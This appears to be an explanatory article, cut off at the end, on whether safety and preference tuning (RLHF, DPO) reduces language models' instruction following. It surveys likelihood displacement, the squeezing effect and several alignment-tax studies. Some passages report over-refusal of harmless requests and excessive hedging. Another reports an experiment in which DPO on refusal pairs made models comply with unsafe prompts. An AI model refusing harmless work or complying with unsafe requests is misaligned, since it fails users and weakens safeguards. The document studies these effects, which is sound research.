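# Does alignment preference data weaken a language model's general instruction following?

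## Preference data and the idea of an alignment tax

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Developers train it further to make it an assistant that answers questions and refuses harmful requests, such as a request for help with a burglary. Much of this further training uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better than the other. Some pairs are meant to make a model more useful in general, and others to make it safer or more honest. Researchers have long asked whether making a model safer reduces some of its abilities, and they call this possible loss an alignment tax. One ability that could suffer is instruction following, which means doing what a request asks, including meeting its constraints on content, format and length, and continuing to do so over several messages.

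### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast collection of text, much of it from the web. The pretrained model holds a great deal of knowledge but follows instructions badly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models, gives an example. When GPT-3, a pretrained model, was asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced a list of other story assignments. That is a reasonable way to continue a page of writing exercises, but it is useless as an answer to the request.

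In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote these answers for about 13,000 prompts.

Preference tuning usually follows SFT and uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In an ordinary pair, the prompt might ask for a two-sentence summary of an article. The chosen answer gives the main point in two sentences, while the rejected answer is accurate but takes five. A safety pair might use a prompt that Ouyang and colleagues tried on InstructGPT, which asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The chosen answer might decline and mention food banks. The rejected answer would list tips on unwatched corners of the shop and switched bar codes, which is roughly what InstructGPT produced.

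In the summary pair, training rewards the answer that follows the instruction more closely, while in the theft pair it rewards the answer that does not carry out the instruction. This is why general-purpose preference data, which reward overall quality on ordinary requests, should be kept separate from safety or value preference data, which reward harmlessness or agreement with stated principles. The concern is that a model trained to refuse help with shoplifting may also hold back on acceptable requests.

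Training for honesty can also favor answers that don't do what the user asked. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) includes a test pair in which someone asks how US presidential elections work. In the better answer, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search, while the worse answer is a fluent explanation with errors in it.

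There are two common ways to train on such pairs. The first, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Developers train it until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The language model then writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the reward for drifting from the model's SFT version. Without a constraint like this, the model can learn to produce high-scoring answers that read badly, because the reward model only approximates what people like.

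Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model without a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that developers can train directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one and measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) motivates this approach by noting that a reliable reward model is hard to train and that a poor one can greatly distort what the language model learns. DPO is simpler than RLHF, and in its standard form it trains on a fixed set of answers, whereas RLHF scores answers that the model has just written. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well a DPO-trained model generalises to prompts unlike those in its training data, compared with one that learned from an explicit reward model.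 This question includes whether training on safety pairs affects answers to harmless requests.

### What "synthetic" can mean

Researchers often describe preference data as synthetic when AI models had some part in making them, and the word covers quite different arrangements.

HH-RLHF, the helpful-and-harmless dataset of Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, contains human comparisons of answers written by language models. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two answers at each turn and picked one to continue with. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful answer. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* answer, so the answer they didn't pick was treated as the better one. The core dataset has about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

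Each harmlessness dialogue continued from the more harmful answer, so the conversation got worse as it went on. Bai and colleagues explain that their models therefore never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request might look like beyond the opening turn. A flat refusal is easy to learn and scores very well on harmlessness, and in an early experiment they expected the resulting model to be hard to provoke but not very helpful. They partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. The problem came at least partly from how they collected the preference pairs, so it can't be attributed to safety alone.

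*UltraFeedback* (2023) is a general-purpose dataset in which AI models supplied both the answers and the labels. AI labels can track human preferences reasonably well. A reward model trained on *UltraFeedback* alone beat earlier open-source reward models by over 6 percent in average accuracy on benchmarks of human preferences.

*Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, describes a third arrangement, in which a model revises its answers according to a short list of written principles. These principles replace human labels for harm. The model had already been trained with RLHF on human comparisons of helpfulness, so the safety training came after general-purpose preference tuning.

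Calling preference data "synthetic" therefore doesn't specify whether the pairs reward general quality or safety, or who judged them. Lambert writes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that AI judging became reliable with GPT-4-class models. He reports that AI-made preference data performs comparably to human data in academic work, but that the leading laboratories still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

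### How the tax got its name, and the first measurements

The idea of an alignment tax is older than preference-tuned assistants. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry points to a 2017 piece by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the extra time needed to develop an aligned AI and to a 2020 talk by Paul Christiano. LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry defines the tax as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to an unaligned alternative, and includes developer time, computing power and lost performance. Work on language models mostly uses the term for lost performance alone, which is the sense relevant to instruction following.

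Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured the alignment tax in language models without any preference tuning. They preceded each test question with a long prompt of fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. On two Python coding tests, smaller models did worse with the prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) did better. On Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, with no clear dependence on model size, and formatting details changed the score far more than the prompt did. They warned that heavier interventions might well reduce performance more.

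RLHF is a heavier intervention, and Ouyang and colleagues did find a loss in performance. The scores below are for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, on tests without worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 (pretrained) | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
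| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, common sense (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

(F1 measures word overlap with a target answer, and BLEU does something similar for translations.)

Even so, the contractors who rated answers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time, and they also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints more often, such as a limit of two paragraphs. The raters who labelled its training comparisons put helpfulness first, so this well-known case of an alignment tax comes mostly from general-purpose preference data and is weak evidence about safety pairs.

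Bai and colleagues, who did train on safety pairs, published a more positive result the following month. They used RLHF to train models of many sizes on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data, then averaged each model's accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. Small models showed what they call severe alignment taxes. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, the tuned models scored higher than the untuned ones when the test gave no worked examples, and about the same when it gave a few. TriviaQA, a trivia test, was the exception.

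Model size may not fully explain the difference. Bai and colleagues note that they collected their comparisons with 52-billion-parameter models, so the answers in the pairs resembled what the largest models would have written. Their multiple-choice format also tended to help large models and hurt small ones. A developer who tunes a small model on answers from bigger models may therefore be at a disadvantage both because the model is small and because the answers differ from what it would have written.

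By 2024 some writers were arguing that alignment could improve capability. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that some alignment methods do this, and gives RLHF as the main example because even laboratories with little interest in safety use it to make their products better. One commenter objected that RLHF usually combines a preference for helpful answers with a preference for harmless ones. The commenter guessed that rewarding helpfulness alone would make the model even more capable, because refusals reduce its capability. The reply was that GPT-4 differs from its pretrained version in far more than refusals. Both could be right, since the commenter compares an RLHF model with one trained only for helpfulness, while the reply compares it with a pretrained model.

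### Instruction following is a separate skill

The benchmarks in these early studies mostly test knowledge and reasoning. A model can get better at following instructions while scoring worse on them, as InstructGPT did.

SQuADv2 scores a model on how closely it reproduces a short target answer, and every extra word lowers its F1. A model that has learned to reply in full, friendly sentences can therefore lose points even when it understood the passage. Bai and colleagues make the related point that RLHF models produce a narrower range of outputs, so a rigidly formatted test may require answers far from anything the model would normally write. A lower score may reflect lost reading ability or a change in style, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

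Another reason is that pretraining already supplies most of the knowledge, and the later stages largely change how the model uses it. GPT-3 presumably had the knowledge to write a frog story but didn't tend to write one when asked.

The main risk from safety and honesty data is the opposite pattern, in which knowledge stays intact but instruction following gets worse. Ouyang and colleagues give a hand-picked example. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and discussed the factors involved before mentioning that the pumpkin might be obliterated. They suspect that this hedging arose partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims. A multiple-choice test of knowledge would miss this fault, so the good results of Bai and colleagues on their seven tests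 are weak evidence about instruction following. Their most relevant evidence is a coding test, on which RLHF improved large models that had been trained on Python. They presume that the models improved because they followed instructions better.

### Worse than what?

Any claim of a loss needs a baseline, and studies of preference tuning can use at least three: the pretrained model, the SFT model, or a model tuned only on general-purpose preferences. The scores in this table are invented.

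| Model | Instructions followed (%) | Reading comprehension (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 20 | 70 |
| After SFT | 60 | 66 |
| SFT, then general-purpose preferences only | 70 | 60 |
| SFT, then general-purpose and safety preferences | 64 | 61 |

The model in the bottom row could be cited for or against safety training, depending on the baseline. In instruction following, it scores 44 points higher than the pretrained model and 4 points higher than the SFT model, but 6 points lower than the model trained on general-purpose preferences only, without the safety pairs. In reading comprehension, it scores 9 points lower than the pretrained model and 5 points lower than the SFT model, but 1 point higher than the model without the safety pairs.

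In published results, too, the measured effect of RLHF depends on the baseline. InstructGPT with pretraining text mixed in scored 59.9 on SQuADv2, about 4 points below GPT-3 and about 2 above the SFT model. On DROP, most of the decline from GPT-3 to the plain RLHF model was already present in the SFT model, whereas on translation nearly all of it came after SFT. These differences are approximate because Ouyang and colleagues started their RLHF runs from a slightly different SFT model than the one in the table, with less training on the contractors' examples and some pretraining text added.

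The pretrained model is nearly useless as a baseline for instruction following, since almost any competent tuning will beat it. The SFT model is the right baseline for testing whether preference tuning as a whole does harm, and a model tuned only on general-purpose preferences is the right one for testing whether the safety content of the data does. The commenter on the negative tax had this last comparison in mind but was answered with a comparison to the pretrained model. Bai and colleagues also measure their benchmark gains against raw models, with no SFT stage in between, so those gains cannot show how much the harmlessness pairs alone hurt performance.

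Even a comparison with a model trained only on general-purpose preferences can mislead if the amount of data differs. Bai and colleagues held the total at 42,000 comparisons when they varied the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data for their reward models. This keeps the amount of training equal, but each safety pair replaces a general-purpose one, so a fall in helpfulness may reflect the missing pairs. Adding safety pairs without removing general-purpose ones avoids this problem but gives one model more training than the other. An experimenter with enough computing time can run both versions and check whether helpfulness falls in each.

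## How preference tuning changes answers outside its training pairs

A language model uses the same parameters for every request, so training it on a preference pair about shoplifting also alters parameters it uses to write summaries or choose tools. How its answers to other requests change depends partly on the loss function, the formula that scores the model on a preference pair and determines the update. The loss function in direct preference optimization (DPO) has no term for answers outside the training pairs.

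### The DPO loss and its gradient

RLHF maximises a reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and a number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* relies on a known result about this problem. In the best possible solution, the model's probability for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $r(x,y)$ is the reward, and then rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

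$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the tuned model's probability for the answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the reference model's, and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Calculating $Z(x)$ is impractical because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we take the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt.

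DPO needs only this difference. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choice, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference in rewards. The function $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma(\beta M)\big]$$

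$$M=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here, $\theta$ stands for the tuned model's parameters, $y_w$ for the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser). $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the pairs in the dataset $D$. The reward margin $M$ measures how much more the tuned model has raised the probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model.

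The gradient follows in two steps. The derivative of $\log\sigma(u)$ is $\sigma(-u)$, so the derivative of $-\log\sigma(\beta M)$ with respect to $M$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the tuned model's two log-probabilities in $M$ depend on $\theta$. For a single pair, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M)\,(g_w-g_l)$$

Here, $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the tuned model's log-probabilities for the chosen and the rejected answer. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, so each update pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta M)$ weights the pair. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the weight is 0.5 at a margin $M$ of zero, 0.12 at 20 and 0.007 at 50. The update shrinks as the model separates the two answers but never reaches zero. *Direct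 Preference Optimization* reports that training without this weight can make the language model degenerate.

### What β and the reference model restrain

A larger $\beta$ makes the weight fall sooner as the margin grows. At a margin of 20, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the weight from 0.12 to about 0.00005, and training almost stops pushing the two answers in that pair apart. The margin is measured relative to the reference model.

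Neither RLHF's restraint on drift nor DPO's covers unrelated requests. In RLHF, the drift penalty applies to whatever answers the model writes, but only for prompts in the training set. DPO's restraint is narrower. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as implicit, since the loss has no separate penalty and uses the reference model only for its probabilities of the two answers in each pair. Other answers to the same prompt do not appear in the loss, nor do answers to prompts outside the training set. If a developer trains only on safety pairs and the model starts to exceed word limits in its summaries, the loss does not change. A high $\beta$ may still help indirectly, because the parameters move less overall, but it does not protect any particular ability.

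How far an update spreads depends on how similar two examples are to the model. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, approximate what one training step on a prompt $x_u$ and answer $y_u$ does to the model's predictions for another prompt $x_o$:

$$\Delta\log\pi(y\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u,y_u)$$

$\eta$ is the step size. $G$ is the push that the loss produces on the training example, and SFT and DPO differ mainly in this term. $K$ compares the gradients of the two examples and is large when the parameters that matter for one prompt also matter for the other. $A$ depends on the model's current predictions for $x_o$ and converts changes in its internal scores into changes in probability.

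In Ren and Sutherland's simplest demonstration, training a small network to read handwritten digits on an image of a 4 also raises the probability that it labels an image of a 9 as "4", because the two digits look alike. They found a similar effect in language models. As supervised fine-tuning went on, the models became more likely to answer one question with the example answer to an unrelated question from the training set. They suggest that this may explain some of the hallucinations that appear after fine-tuning.

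*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. It looks only at the first token (a word or word fragment) of the answer, because earlier research found that this token largely determines whether the model refuses. On this account, if $K$ is large for the two prompts, training a model to begin its reply to a shoplifter with a refusal should also make it more likely to refuse a shopkeeper who asks how thieves avoid cameras. The training would probably affect a request to translate a recipe less, though the formula alone doesn't give the size of the effect.

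### Both answers can become less likely

The loss depends only on the margin, so very different changes to the model can produce the same loss. In this invented example, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives both answers a log-probability of −100.

| Tuned model | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both answers fall | −110 | −130 | 20 | 0.13 |
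| Only the chosen answer rises | −80 | −100 | 20 | 0.13 |
| Both answers rise | −60 | −80 | 20 | 0.13 |

In the second row, the chosen answer's log-probability has fallen by 10 and the rejected answer's by 30, so the margin has grown by 20. Training has gone as well as in the two rows below by the measure that DPO optimises, but the chosen answer is now about 22,000 times ($e^{10}$) less likely than before.

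The change is smaller than that figure suggests, because any particular long answer is extremely unlikely to begin with. If the answer has 100 tokens, its average log-probability per token falls from −1 to −1.1, so the probability of a typical token falls from 37 to 33 percent. The effect on users depends on which other tokens become more likely. Writing "roughly" instead of "about" does no harm, but a model that drops a required heading has become worse at following instructions.

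The chosen answer's probability can fall even though the gradient pushes it up, because the downward push on the rejected answer acts through the same parameters and can outweigh the upward push.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall likelihood displacement. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while training reduces the loss. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

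Earlier researchers had attributed the chosen answer's loss of probability to model size, the SFT stage, or interference among the many training pairs or the many tokens in each answer. Razin and colleagues tried to limit these factors as much as they could. They took prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, gave each model a short round of SFT, and then ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. The chosen token still lost probability in every run. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts.

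| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, and a variant of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |

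The largest drop in probability in the table, for Llama-3-8B trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", was the least harmful because the probability moved to other spellings of "Yes". The harmful drops occurred when the chosen and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing. Results were similar without the SFT stage, so SFT can't be the whole cause.

Training a model to prefer No to Never can also raise the score of Yes, because of how the model scores tokens. It stores a list of numbers, or vector, for each token and scores the token by comparing this vector with its internal state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each vector has one entry for negation and one for plainness, so that No is (2, 1), Never is (3, 0) and Yes is (−2, 1). DPO moves the internal state in the direction of No minus Never, which is (−1, 1). Each token's score changes by the product of its vector with that direction,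 so Never loses 3, No loses 1 and Yes gains 3. The gap between No and Never widens as intended, but Yes gains as well. This happens because the subtraction cancels the negation that No and Never share, and since Never has more negation than No, the remaining direction points away from negation and towards Yes.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity). To compute it, they sum the model's internal states over each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. They tested the score on the general-purpose dataset *UltraFeedback* by training on sets of 512 pairs, with scores that differed from set to set. The higher a set's scores, the further the probability of its chosen answers fell, and in the sets with the lowest scores that probability rose.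 The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall.

Their most consequential experiment used safety data. A model wrote two answers to each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT already refused often, so in over 70 percent of pairs both answers were refusals and a reward model picked the better one. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma. The rates also fell on held-out prompts. Refusal rates did not fall after training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores.

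In this experiment, training on safety pairs made the models more willing to comply with unsafe prompts. The experiment didn't measure whether they became worse at following ordinary instructions. Razin and colleagues note that developers have used DPO and similar methods to improve general instruction following, and they infer that displacement may often be benign in that setting. A fall in the log-probability of chosen responses is therefore a reason to test a model, but it is weak evidence of harm by itself.

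### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland offer another explanation for why the chosen answer's probability falls, based on what happens when training pushes down an answer the model was already unlikely to give. The model turns its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Pushing one token down lowers its score and raises the score of each other token in proportion to how likely that token already is, so the most likely token gets by far the largest boost.

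The invented numbers below show one large update that lowers the probability of token D. D starts out unlikely on the left and likely on the right.

| Token | D unlikely, before (%) | After (%) | D likely, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 89.3 | 45 | 64.8 |
| B | 12 | 6.8 | 10 | 10.2 |
| C | 7 | 3.8 | 5 | 4.8 |
| D (pushed down) | 1 | 0.2 | 40 | 20.2 |

On the left, D could lose less than one point, but A gained more than nine, mostly from B and C, which the update did not target. If B were the start of a good answer, it would now be about half as likely. On the right, nearly all of A's gain came from D, and B and C hardly changed. Ren and Sutherland call the pattern on the left the squeezing effect.

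This helps explain why the source of the answers matters. When a person or another model wrote the pair, the model being trained may be unlikely to produce either answer. The margin starts at zero for every pair, so training initially pushes the rejected answer down at full strength even if the model would almost never write it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, attributes the squeezing effect to such "easy negatives". When the model has just written the rejected answer itself, the case is closer to the right-hand side of the table.

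To test the idea, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from either HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. They also tracked answers outside the training data, such as ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen and rejected answers. Under DPO, every kind of answer they tracked became less likely. The likelihood of rejected answers fell fastest. Rephrasings of chosen answers fell faster than the chosen answers themselves, whose likelihood DPO directly pushes up.

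At each position in the chosen answer, Ren and Sutherland measured the log-probability of the token the model rated most likely. Over eight passes through the data, the sum of these values rose from −113 to −63, which means the model had become much more confident in whatever it already favoured. They suggest that this could cause the repeated phrases seen in some tuned models.

Eight passes is a lot of training on a small set, and log-probabilities don't show whether users would notice the effect. A second experiment gives some evidence that they would. Before DPO, Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected answers would no longer be unlikely when DPO pushed them down. This made the model slightly worse at first. ChatGPT, used as a judge, preferred its answers to those of an ordinary SFT model only 47 percent of the time. After both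 models went through the same four passes of DPO training, ChatGPT preferred the modified model's answers 69 percent of the time, and Claude preferred them 60 percent of the time.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon. It attributes the effect to the push down on rejected answers, which makes the model's errors grow quickly in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. But the original explanations of the two differ. With one-token answers, the push up on the chosen token and the push down on the rejected one act on the same list of probabilities, and in the simple softmax picture their effects on all other tokens cancel. The geometry of the token vectors can explain why the probability of No falls in that case, but squeezing can't. In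 longer answers, the chosen and rejected texts diverge after a few tokens, and from there only the push down acts on the rejected text.

The explanations also have different implications for which data to avoid. Razin and colleagues' results suggest avoiding pairs of answers that are too similar, such as two refusals, while Ren and Sutherland's suggest avoiding rejected answers that the model would hardly ever write. A developer who makes the rejected answers absurdly bad avoids the first problem but may run into the second.

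*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's push toward preferred answers from its push away from rejected ones and measures each one's effect on the model's final behaviour. The push away from rejected answers had no clear role in final behaviour on data like the training set, but it did shape behaviour on other data, mainly later in training. This fits the idea that suppressing rejected answers has side effects that a developer could miss by checking only prompts like those in the training pairs.

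### A direct test on three exact-format tasks

Most of this evidence concerns probabilities or refusals. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) measured whether a model still did its other tasks correctly as the margin grew. The model, Qwen3.5-4B, had already gone through SFT on questions about company filings. Yuan trained it with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters, here 0.034 percent of the total.

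The loss was DPO with two changes. It averaged log-probabilities per token, to stop answers from gaining an advantage through length alone, and it added an SFT term that rewards imitating the chosen answer. SFT terms are a common remedy for likelihood displacement.

The 549 training pairs were synthetic and had nothing to do with safety. In 378 of them, the chosen answer was a detailed analysis of about 200 words. GPT-4o-mini produced the rejected answer by cutting that text to under half its length and removing numbers, dates and section references. In the other 171 pairs, the chosen answer called the right software tool and the rejected answer named a wrong one. All 549 pairs count as general-purpose preference data, though they come from one narrow field.

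Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds and tested each model on 160 items per task, using the SFT model as the baseline. In the extraction task, the model had to return a company's stock symbol, a section of the filing and a date in a fixed format. The tool-call task required a correct call in JSON. In the routing task, the model had to answer with exactly one of five labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE.

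| Task | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) | 90% interval across seeds | 90% interval across items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 |
| JSON tool calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

Yuan judged these changes with an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming no difference, so a study with too little data can find "no significant loss" because it couldn't have detected one. An equivalence test starts by assuming a large difference, here at least 5 points in either direction, and checks whether the data rule it out. They do if the whole 90 percent interval lies between −5 and +5. (The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5 percent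 error rate.) Yuan required both intervals to meet this standard and at least seven of the eight seeds to stay within 5 points.

Extraction met every criterion. The tool-call task narrowly failed because its interval across items reaches −5.31, just past the 5-point limit on losses. Both of its intervals lie entirely below zero, so the loss is probably real but may be small. Most of the new errors were wrong stock symbols in otherwise valid calls. The 5-point limit is Yuan's own choice and corresponds to 8 of the 160 items. A developer for whom a three-point loss is too large would need a stricter limit.

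Routing failed for every seed, and final accuracy ranged from 49 to 77 percent. Partway through training, almost 20 percent of answers broke the format, typically with an invented label such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, which has the right style but isn't one of the five valid labels. By the end, this had fallen to about 11 percent, while valid but wrong labels had risen to about 26 percent. Inventing a label is a failure of instruction following, and it occurred in a model whose preference pairs contained no routing examples.

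At the same point in training, extraction also appeared to collapse under exact-match scoring, with accuracy averaging 61.6 percent across seeds. Almost all of the apparent errors were answers that gave a section as "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When the scorer accepted either form, accuracy was 98.8 percent. Yuan had noticed the problem in a pilot run and set the new scoring rule before the main experiment. The facts in those answers were right, so the strict score was misleading as a measure of whether the model could still read a filing. It is less clearly wrong as a measure of instruction following, because "1" is an error if the prompt specifies "Item 1" and a downstream program depends on it.

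Yuan also tracked the log-probability of the correct answers, none of which were in the training pairs. It fell on all three tasks, by 0.15 per token for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for routing. The fall for tool calls was more than two-thirds as large as the fall for routing, but tool-call accuracy dropped by only 3.5 points, compared with 30 for routing. On extraction, wrong answers lost two to three and a half times as much log-probability as correct ones, so the correct answer's lead grew. The size of the fall in log-probability is therefore a poor guide to the loss of accuracy, which also depends on how competing answers change.

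More than 96 percent of the margin between chosen and rejected answers came from making the rejected answers less likely, while the likelihood of the chosen answers stayed close to its starting value. By the end of training, a typical token in a rejected answer was about a million times less likely than under the reference model. That figure comes from the compressed, four-bit version of the model that Yuan trained and tested. On the uncompressed model, the same trained parameters produced a margin less than half as large.

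Yuan doesn't claim that this suppression broke the routing task. The margin's composition shows only how the model came to separate the pairs, and the damage could have come from the push down on rejected answers, the push up on chosen ones or the SFT term. Yuan did no run without the SFT term, which would help distinguish these causes. A run with only the SFT term would also help, since over two-thirds of the chosen answers were long analyses, and imitating those might by itself make a model worse at replying with a single label.

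Why routing suffered most is also uncertain. Yuan suggests that its one-word labels are the format least like the long analyses that dominated the preference pairs. But extraction also had no examples in the preference data and did fine, perhaps because at least half of its items involved the same companies and filing sections as the training pairs. Three tasks are too few to separate these explanations. The tasks are also narrow, come from one field, and have easily distinguished answers, and Yuan used one small model and trained only a small fraction of its parameters. The 30-point loss therefore can't be used to estimate what a typical chat model loses.

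## Which preference pairs cause the most loss

Yuan's 549 pairs came from two templates, so that experiment can't show whether a particular kind of pair caused the damage on routing. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), Kim, Lian and colleagues compared different kinds of pairs in HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022. They scored every pair on three features, trained separate models on high-scoring and low-scoring pairs, and compared how much general ability each model lost.

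They trained two finished chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with DPO at a $\beta$ of 0.1. They define the loss as the fall in average accuracy, compared with the chat model before this extra training, on five tests: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), ARC-Challenge (school science), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), HumanEval (short Python programs) and IFEval (single-turn instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit). They also report an alignment gain, which is the rise in how often the model gives the chosen answer in an unseen HH-RLHF pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This gain does not directly measure the answers that the model writes.

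### Prior leaning, length and word overlap

The prior leaning, which Kim and colleagues call the reference margin, is how much likelier the untuned model finds the chosen answer than the rejected one, averaged per token:

$$\Delta p_{\mathrm{ref}}=\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

$|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the two answers' lengths in tokens. If the chosen answer's tokens have an average log-probability of −0.8 and the rejected answer's −1.6, the leaning is +0.8. Kim and colleagues argue that both extremes are risky. When the leaning is large and positive, the model has little left to learn from the pair, and training only strengthens a preference it already has. When the leaning is large and negative, training has to reverse a strong preference, which requires a large change to the parameters. Their risk score therefore grows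 with the size of the leaning in either direction. For Llama, they weight positive leanings three times as heavily because they had observed that these did more harm.

A pair the model already gets right can still do harm, because DPO starts every pair's reward margin at zero, however strongly the model already prefers the chosen answer. A strong leaning toward the chosen answer can also mean that the model would hardly ever write the rejected one, which is the condition for Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect. Kim and colleagues did not test whether squeezing explains their results.

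The length difference is the number of tokens in the chosen answer minus the number in the rejected one. Word overlap measures how much vocabulary the prompt and chosen answer share with a sample of general tasks, giving more weight to distinctive words. Kim and colleagues expected high overlap to be risky because they reasoned that texts with the same vocabulary depend on the same parameters.

### How length enters the margin

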